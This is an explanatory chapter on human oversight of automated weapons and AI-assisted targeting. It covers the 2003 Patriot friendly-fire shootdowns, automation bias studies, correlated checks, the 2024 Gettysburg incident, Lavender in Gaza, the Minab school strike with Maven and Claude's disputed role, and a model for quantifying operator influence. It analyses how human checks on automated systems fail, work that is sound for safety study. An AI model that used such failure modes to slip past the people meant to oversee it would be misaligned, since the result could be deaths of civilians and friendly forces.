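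An assurance case can also give false comfort, because the people who write it usually want the system approved. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a completed safety case, the traditional form of assurance case, when it caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found the safety case full of errors and partly blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. An independent reviewer should therefore look for ways each claim could be false.

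Someone also has to keep the assurance case up to date. If engineers retrain the munition's recogniser, the evidence about the boundary monitor still applies, but the 299 trials and the red team's attacks tested only version 7. Until engineers have tested version 8, the assurance case supports the claim that the new munition will stay inside its boundary, but not the claim about what it will attack there.

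## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

Flight tests and assurance cases help only if someone acts on the evidence they produce. Patriot, a mobile American air-defence system, had been in service for 19 years when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, and testers already knew it had trouble identifying friendly aircraft. In the first two weeks of the invasion, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot radar.

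### How a Patriot battery fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where a small crew watches symbols on a screen. Each symbol marks a track, the software's record of an object the radar appears to have detected. The software classifies the object partly by how it moves. A battalion command centre coordinates several batteries.

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the US classes it as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Such weapons do not need the senior review when they defend troops against missiles.

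In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. His early studies suggested that the mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its rules handled ambiguous cases in crowded airspace badly. The Army initially told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for manual control, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was pleased with the results and came to rely on the mode.

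### The Tornado, 23 March

Tornado ZG710 was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 17,900 feet, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed an object coming straight at them, marked with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions.

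The crew had about one minute to decide. They challenged the object through IFF (identification friend or foe), which uses a radio signal to request a coded reply from an aircraft's transponder, and received no answer. Neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would have replied.

The crew had little else to check because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. A neighbouring battery had to relay its radio messages, and the crew could not see the wider air picture. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its battalion. The term did not refer to the software's mode. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The board thought that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

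### The F-16, 24 March

Allied pilots were already wary of Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that several crews had to manoeuvre violently and call for help when a Patriot radar locked on to them.

The day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The crew had left the battery in automatic mode while they took cover, and it had misidentified the jet as hostile, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The pilot thought the battery was an enemy one and had to assume that a missile might follow within seconds. He fired a HARM anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery* reported at the time.

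The crew had understandably stopped supervising the battery to protect themselves, but an operator can stop an automatic engagement only from the controls. Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the pilot saw a real signal, had very little time and misidentified its source.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They kept the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone made a launcher ready.

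Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier from central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the command centre marked the track as a ballistic missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", according to the official summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

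*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes the second battery's screen in more detail. Robert Riggs, a television reporter, had travelled with the battery but left before the shootdown, and he relied partly on unnamed sources for his account of it. They told him that the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery. The crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but they had only seconds left, and the interceptors launched before anyone looked.

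The tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a launch, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. In that mode, the first launcher to become ready would fire. The Washington Post described it as an order to launch, but the official summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* supports Hawley, because it refers to ordering the battery to "launch status". White saw two missiles rise and had less than ten seconds to evade them.

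The standby arrangement failed because it relied on the director remembering how two settings interacted. US policy now calls for testers to examine such transitions between operating states. A test of this transition would have shown that switching to "ready" with a hostile track on the screen would make the system fire.

Investigators disagree about what caused the radar track. The official finding was that operators mistook White's jet for a missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and believes there was nothing at its location. In his account, the interceptor activated its own seeker near the supposed target to search for a missile and detected White's F/A-18 instead. If he is right, checking the track's speed might not have helped, because a phantom track could have shown a missile's speed.

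One piece of evidence favours the official account. On the screen of another battery, about 100 miles to the south, the label for White's wingman changed from unknown aircraft to ballistic missile. Riggs's sources said that battery's officers had orders to launch but examined the flight data first and held fire. None of the battalion's data recorders were working that night, so investigators could not reconstruct the events precisely.

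### Causes at each stage

Some of the causes date from the design stage. The rules for classifying anti-radiation missiles covered many models from around the world, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them. The British board thought the rules should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had. The software did what its specification required, so this was a failure of validation, as with the hypothetical munition built for the desert and sent to farmland.

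The Tornado's design also allowed the transponder to lose power without triggering a cockpit warning, and the board concluded that this had probably happened. Ground crew had checked the transponder before engine start, but nobody was required to confirm a reply after take-off. An air-defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault, but that did not show that the transponder had worked, because the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any challenge during the mission.

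Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational test office, told Government Executive that joint tests had exposed the wider identification problem in the early 1990s. Later exercises in the region showed that crews could positively identify too few aircraft, partly because too many identification queries at once overloaded the transponders. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix the problem.

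More warnings came just before the invasion. A battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks, but the Army did not tell the units in Kuwait that supported the Marines. In Kuwait, Riggs watched a contractor burst into an operations centre shouting at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly fired on an F-18. Testers and troops had both detected the danger, but the people who could have changed the system or warned every crew did neither.

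Training made these faults more dangerous. Instructors taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and crews had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft. The British board found that the crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but its training had not focused on false alarms or on Iraq's particular weapons.

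The next errors occurred during deployment. The battery that hit the Tornado went into action without its communications equipment and had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Planners had also set the Tornado's return route without properly considering where the Patriot batteries were.

Commanders then chose the operating mode. The Defense Science Board considered largely automatic operation suitable for heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or individual flights. Patriot shot down only one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties, but two of the 11 objects it engaged, or 18%, were friendly.

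By the formula for trials without a failure, testers would need about 61,500 failure-free flights to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 20,500. That is more than coalition aircraft flew in the whole month, and some of those flights never came near a battery. Ordinary testing could not have measured a risk this small directly, so the known weaknesses in IFF mattered even more.

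### Vigilance and automation bias

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked the Army's researchers how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists had studied this problem since the Second World War, when radar operators tended to miss faint signals late in a watch. In 1948 Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of them in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

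Patriot operators also have trouble catching the software's mistakes because it is usually right. In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers did two manual tasks in a flight simulator while software monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed to correct a fault. They noticed about four-fifths of these failures when the software's reliability varied during the session, but only about a third when it stayed constant, because its steady performance had led them to stop checking.

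Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some students in a simulated cockpit a computer aid that was mostly reliable. When the aid failed to report an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

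Experience does not reliably prevent operators from trusting a false automated warning. Mosier and her colleagues gave professional pilots a false engine-fire message in a simulator. Every pilot who faced it shut down the engine, although the other instruments gave normal readings, and many later remembered confirming signs that had not been there.

These percentages do not transfer directly to Patriot crews, who had different equipment and believed their lives were at risk. But the experiments make it hard to blame the shootdowns on unusually careless operators. The Army gave crews long, uneventful watches and software that was mostly right, then told them to trust the software. Hawley goes further and argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic. He thinks crews should use difficult cases to learn when the software deserves trust, and he considers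 it unrealistic to expect even good operators to stay constantly alert.

### Why agreement between checks can mislead

Two batteries and a command centre agreed that White's jet was a missile. If each would miss one such error in ten, and they failed independently, all three would miss it only one time in a thousand. But checks that share a cause of failure protect far less than this. Engineers estimate the effect with a simple approximation called the beta-factor model:

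chance that every check misses the error = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ

Here *q* is the chance that one check misses an error, β is the share of those misses that come from a common cause, and *n* is the number of checks. If *q* is 10% and β is one half, two checks both miss the error 0.05 + 0.05² = 5.25% of the time.

| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, if half the misses share a cause |
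|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |

A third check of the same kind hardly helps, because it cannot remove the 5% of errors that come from the shared cause. If a different kind of check also misses one error in ten, but for unrelated reasons, the chance that every check misses an error falls from 5.25% to about 0.5%. Even a check that misses half of all errors would lower it to 2.6%, if its failures were unrelated to those of the others.

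Two checks are independent if the failure of one doesn't make the failure of the other more likely. In practice, they need to use different data, sensors or methods, and not share a power supply or radio link. People also need to reach their own conclusions before they hear anyone else's. A second person looking at the same screen may add little. Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews made about as many automation-bias errors as people working alone.

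The checks on White's jet met few of these conditions. Both batteries used the same type of radar, similar software and crews with the same training, and the command centre relied on tracks from the batteries. Each report made the others seem more credible. Nobody has measured β for this case, but it must have been far from zero. The battery that held its fire did better because its crew looked at different information, the flight data, and was far enough back to have time to do so.

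The Tornado's transponder failure affected two checks that seemed separate. The lack of an IFF reply helped lead the software to classify the aircraft as a missile, and then seemed to confirm that classification when the Patriot crew challenged the aircraft. The crew also lacked communications equipment, so they could not see the wider air picture and may have found it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes. Loading those codes might not have saved the Tornado, though, because a transponder without power would probably not have answered in Mode 1 either. A radar plot from another unit that had tracked the aircraft out of Iraq would have been a more independent check.

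The same arithmetic applies when several people approve a list of recommended targets based on the same intelligence.

### Who answered for the deaths, and what changed

US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Like the board, the British defence minister Ivor Caplin blamed several factors. Those he listed in Parliament included the transponder (Caplin, 2004).

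The F/A-18 inquiry found that soldiers had broken the procedures for making launchers ready. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In December 2004 Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want the soldiers punished.

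This was probably the right outcome for the operators, who had seconds to overrule a system they had been told to trust. But officials had a decade to improve IFF, and the published findings did not name anyone responsible for the failure to fix it. The families waited 14 months for an explanation in one case and 20 in the other, and American law makes it hard to sue over deaths in combat.

The quickest change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but Hawley points out that it practically removed Patriot from combat, since a ballistic missile can arrive before a unit gets permission. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still controlled Patriot's firing when Hawley wrote in 2017.

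Other changes addressed particular causes. The Army gave battalion command centres satellite radios and improved the classification software (U.S. Army, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, 2004). British commanders recommended that every aircraft confirm an IFF reply after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of transponder failure. These are good remedies because they let someone notice a failure that would otherwise go undetected.

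Training changed less. Patriot crews now practise with false tracks and learn to question the software's classifications, but Hawley found that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming expert. In tests of new Patriot software, crews kept making mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

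More than twenty years later, the crew of the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg made a similar mistake in the Red Sea. They were defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Late on 21 December, Greenwich time, they mistook F/A-18 Super Hornets for anti-ship cruise missiles as the jets returned to the carrier. They fired two missiles about a minute apart. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the second missed another jet by one or two plane-lengths.

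Identification had failed again. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF had broken down repeatedly during the deployment and that the sailors on watch did not know it was not working properly. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been out for about three hours that evening. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the watch team believed all friendly aircraft had landed and had labelled the two jets "unknown".

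Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the cruiser's crew had poor information about the aircraft around them. The cruiser, Gettysburg, had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had not joined the planning for that day's strikes. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not challenge the captain's mistake strongly enough.

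The main difference was that Patriot's automatic mode launched the missiles at White's jet when a launcher became ready, whereas Gettysburg's captain decided to shoot. Having a person decide did not prevent the error, because the captain and the people meant to correct him all lacked reliable information about which aircraft were friendly. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

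The Navy also treated the person in charge differently. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that investigators found the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", but added that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. It says it took action against all the operators involved, but it has not published the penalties. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted he had failed to assess the combined risk of faulty equipment and inexperienced crews.

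The investigation also led the Navy to find that the IFF software problem affected other ships. By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that Gettysburg and many of those ships use.

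## Human approval of AI-recommended targets in Gaza and Iran

In the recent wars in Gaza and Iran, software recommended targets but a person had to approve each strike, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had seconds to stop a weapon that would otherwise fire. Israel's Lavender and the American Maven Smart System are therefore decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons, and the US senior review does not cover software of this kind.

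The Gaza and Iran cases still test how well human review works. Governments often answer worries about autonomy by promising that a person will make the final decision. If reviewers miss most mistakes when a strike requires their approval, they will probably do no better with a weapon that attacks unless someone objects.

The evidence has serious gaps. Most public information about Lavender comes from anonymous Israeli officers, and the Israeli army denies much of it. Unnamed American officials have provided most of the explanations of the worst strike in Iran, and the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

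### How Lavender reportedly worked

The main account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war described a system that rated nearly every one of Gaza's 2.3 million people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

Engineers trained Lavender on data about known militants, and it then looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. In 2021, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, wrote a book about building such a system, though the book does not name Lavender. His examples of incriminating characteristics included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

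Someone has to choose the rating above which a person becomes a target. The officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people at its peak, most of them supposedly junior militants, and that the number changed with the threshold. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that commanders shouted at his unit for more.

According to the officers, the army at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then told officers to treat a marking much like an order. They no longer had to find out why the software had marked someone or look at the underlying intelligence.

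For junior militants, the one remaining check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. An officer confirmed this, often by listening to a voice. B., one of these officers, estimated that he spent about 20 seconds on each target. He said he handled dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Officers also had to consider how many civilians a strike might kill. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army set a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, without weighing each case. Other software tracked the marked men and sent an alert when they entered their family homes.

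The officers' accounts of the timing are not fully consistent. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war, but others said the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks in. The officers may have worked in different units, or Lavender may have been in heavy use before its formal approval. It is uncertain how long officers worked at the pace B. described.

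### The Israeli military's denial

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, told The Guardian that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each strike.

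Part of the military's account is compatible with the officers', because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Calling Lavender a database also does little to resolve the disagreement, because a database sorted by rating works as a target list if officers have orders to act on it.

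The denial of any predictive system is harder to accept. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said the army had used it in May 2021, and stressed that people make the final decisions. The tool may not have been Lavender, but the army evidently had a similar system before the war.

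The phrase "independent examination" is ambiguous, because an analyst who opens a target's file may see only what other software has selected. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, explains that Israel collects far too much raw data for people to clean by hand, so software typically does some of the sorting first. To resolve the dispute, outsiders would need the army's records, ideally including when officers opened and approved each target.

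### What the reported figures imply

If officers spent 20 seconds on each of 37,000 people, reviewing the whole list would have taken about 206 hours. The table compares this with slower reviews.

| Time per person | Total review time | Time for 100 officers, each working 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | about 2 hours |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 hours | about 8 days |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | about 23 days |

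A proper review would have been slow but possible. B.'s workload also suggests this, since 60 approvals at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes of an officer's day. Officers had other work, but the shortage of time came at least partly from how many targets commanders wanted and how soon.

An error rate of 10% would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list had no real link to the armed groups. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and strikes on homes also killed people who were never on it.

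The 10% figure is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error would put the true rate between about 6.6% and 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. A larger sample would not fix the test's two main weaknesses.

The first weakness is that the staff counted an identification as correct if the person was affiliated with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. A source who worked with the data science team said the training data included civil defence workers, whose patterns of communication resemble those of other civilians. A reviewer who used an equally loose definition would have marked some of the resulting mistakes as correct.

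The other weakness is that the threshold moved. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original threshold marks 20,000 people, 10% of them wrongly. Officers then lower it and mark 17,000 more, 30% of them wrongly, because these people resemble known militants less closely. The list now contains 7,100 mistakes, or 19%, even though the test of the original threshold was accurate. The officers would have needed to check a new sample each time they lowered the threshold.

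The remaining human check could catch every woman on the list but no man whom Lavender had marked by mistake. The officers' examples of mistakes included police, civil defence workers, men with the same name as a militant, and people who had been given a militant's old phone. B. said the most common mistake arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. If nine in ten of the 3,700 people marked by mistake were men, the check would have caught 370 people and missed 3,330.

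Some officers defended the arrangement. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger do distort judgment, but that is a reason to combine the software with a calm reviewer rather than drop the review. Another officer thought verification was worth the time only when the target was a senior commander. The legal duty to verify targets has no exception for lower ranks, and a suspected militant's rank has no bearing on whether he is a militant.

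### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian harm, identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The local Iranian prosecutor gave a total of 156 deaths, including 120 pupils.

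The school stood in the same walled compound as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and its building had once been part of that base, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that the school was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a painted sports field appeared. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school also had a website and years of other online activity.

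The evidence points strongly to an American strike. Reuters describes video of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, hitting buildings nearby, and a US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. According to Airwars, the United States said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base but had not formally admitted harming civilians by June. President Trump suggested in March, without offering evidence, that Iran might have Tomahawks, and said in late June, "I don't think it was us."

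The explanation of how it happened is less certain, because it comes mainly from unnamed officials. Put in order, their accounts describe a mistake that survived one check after another:

- An analyst recognised the building as a school as early as 2019, but the finding did not reach enough of the agencies and staffs involved, an official told the Associated Press.
- The building stayed on file as a military target. A letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026), citing public reporting, adds that the department kept revalidating it.
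- The Defense Intelligence Agency passed it to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, with a code marking it as military, according to The New York Times.
- Central Command created the strike coordinates from this outdated information, as two sources told CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* in March.
- Senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, CNN reported in July. Two of its sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

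According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the platform used to develop targets had these alerts built in. In this account, the software flagged a problem and people overrode it. The news organisations' accounts support one another, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because they may have spoken to some of the same officials.

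The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites as a safeguard. Wes Bryant, who worked at its civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the centre. An accurate list could have stopped the strike even if the target file was wrong, provided the list didn't rely on that same file.

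The same news agency reported in July that investigators had finished much of their work and Central Command was reviewing the findings. Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) states that the report was still unpublished on 26 November, nine months after the strike. The department took less than a month to accept responsibility and describe what had gone wrong after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

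### The disputed role of Maven and Claude

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combines intelligence and command software and grew out of Project Maven's work on drone video. O'Connor reports that it helped American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

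O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI, old intelligence and ignored warnings among the causes that press reports give for the Minab strike. Iran has publicly accused the United States of using Palantir and Anthropic products in its military operations, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026).

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision in the strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but he was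 giving his opinion, not describing the investigation.

Even if all these statements are true, they don't show whether the software was at fault. The wrong label was reportedly in the government's files before the war, so a planner with paper maps might have made the same mistake. Maven could have worked as designed and still passed the label to the person approving the strike, perhaps making it seem more authoritative than it would have in an old paper file. The statement that a human made the final decision doesn't establish what that person saw, how long they had or whether they could have said no.

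A thousand targets in the first 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but this does not show how long each review took, because many people can work at once. If 20 officers were approving targets at all times, each target could have had almost half an hour. In Minab, the seven years in which nobody corrected the record mattered more than the pace that day. A few extra minutes of review would have helped only if the reviewer had used them to look at a recent image instead of rereading the old label.

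Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have "exceedingly small" windows to review targets, and that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software assembles so much of the intelligence. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for the claim by Maven's supporters that it makes targeting more accurate and reduces harm. A rise in deaths after the military adopted the software does not show that the software caused it, since the fighting may also have changed, but those who claim a benefit should have data to support it.

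Software could also have helped prevent the strike. A program that compares old and new satellite images might have detected a new playground on a military base. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He thinks whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

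### Measuring an operator's influence

Officials can truthfully say that a person approved every strike even if that person never changed anything. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to estimate how much of the outcome comes from the operator and how much the machine had already determined.

It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an event has possible results with probabilities *p*, its entropy in bits is:

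H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event whose result is certain has an entropy of 0. Let *Y* be the machine's recommendation and *Z* the final outcome, such as "attack" or "do not attack". The operator's causal share is the uncertainty left in the outcome once the recommendation is known, divided by the total uncertainty:

causal share = H(*Z* given *Y*) / H(*Z*)

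Suppose the software recommends an attack in half of all cases and advises against one in the other half. An operator who always agrees leaves no uncertainty once the recommendation is known, so the share is 0. Now suppose the operator overrides 5% of recommendations at random. Anyone who knows the recommendation can still predict the outcome 95% of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is:

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

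Half of all cases still end in an attack, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the operator's share is about 0.29. This share is much larger than the fraction of decisions the operator changed (1 in 20), because entropy rises steeply when a certain outcome becomes slightly uncertain.

It also does not measure whether the changes were good. In the next table, the software makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 50 wrong. Of those 50, 25 are recommendations to attack and 25 are recommendations not to attack. The operators who override 50 recommendations also override 25 of each kind.

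| What the operator does | Mistakes in the final decisions | Causal share |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 50 | 0 |
| Overrides exactly the 50 wrong recommendations | 0 | 0.29 |
| Overrides 50 recommendations at random | about 95 | 0.29 |
| Overrides 50 correct recommendations | 100 | 0.29 |
| Does the opposite every time | 950 | 0 |

The best and worst ways of overriding 50 recommendations get the same score, because the formula doesn't account for which decisions were correct. The operator in the last row causes 950 mistakes but scores 0, because the outcome is perfectly predictable from the recommendation.

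The reviewers' causal share also depends on how often the software recommends an attack. Suppose a system marks 37,000 of 2.3 million people, as Lavender reportedly did, and reviewers reject 5% of those marked and never add anyone. Their causal share over the whole population is about 0.04, because the software alone determines the outcome for everyone it leaves unmarked. Comparing the causal shares for two systems therefore makes little sense unless the systems are used on similar mixes of cases.

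Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simplified weapon that classifies objects and lets an operator authorise or abort each attack. The machine and the operator each observe a different property of the object, such as heat or shape, and neither can always tell a target from something else. The operator knows exactly how accurate the machine is and combines both sources of information optimally.

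A sensible operator in this position relies more on the machine as it becomes more accurate, so the operator's causal share falls even though the operator always makes the final decision. The two researchers conclude that a general policy of keeping a human in the loop is misleading, because a person can hold a major role and still have little effect. But a low share is not necessarily bad. If the machine is better at recognising tanks, an operator who overrides it more often will cause more mistakes.

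They acknowledge that the model assumes stable conditions and ignores time. Both simplifications are badly wrong for Lavender, because its threshold kept changing and its reviewers reportedly had 20 seconds to check each target. Operators also seldom know how accurate their software is. Because the model averages over many decisions, it cannot be used to establish how much one officer contributed to one strike.

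The pair later tested the model in two laboratory experiments, published as *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021). Participants sorted items into categories with help from systems of differing accuracy. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the influence participants actually had and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was participants who were poor at the task but had a very accurate system. They relied on it too little and took on more responsibility than was optimal.

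That is the opposite of the automation bias that contributed to the Patriot shootdowns. People can trust a machine too much or too little, so an army that ordered its reviewers to override more often might cause more mistakes. The participants also had no commander pressing them for more targets, and their errors killed no one, so the experiments are better evidence for the model than for how soldiers behave.

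The word "responsibility" in the model's name can mislead because it refers to causation, not blame. Douer and Meyer warn that an operator may carry full legal responsibility for an outcome they barely influenced. Conversely, an officer who had the time and authority to check a target but chose to approve everything would score 0, but the score would not excuse the officer. Courts need to know what each person knew and could have done, which entropy does not measure.

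### What would make approval a real check

**Time** is the easiest condition to plan for. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, 40 reviewers working eight-hour shifts can handle 640 targets a day. A commander who wants 1,000 a day has to find more reviewers or accept fewer targets. Without such a limit, the faster the software recommends targets, the less time reviewers spend on each one.

Some attacks can't wait half an hour. A mobile missile launcher may fire and leave within minutes, and people on the reviewer's own side could die because of a delay. But urgency is a weak reason for a short review when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for decades, or a low-ranking man asleep at home. An army could allow short reviews for targets that pose an immediate threat and require full reviews for all others.

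Independent information must come from a source other than the data behind the recommendation. For Lavender, reviewers could have confirmed who was using a phone that week. For Minab, a recent satellite image or a web search might have been enough to show that the target was a school. Revalidating the school repeatedly from the same old record added almost nothing because the checks weren't independent, just as a second Patriot battery added little to the first.

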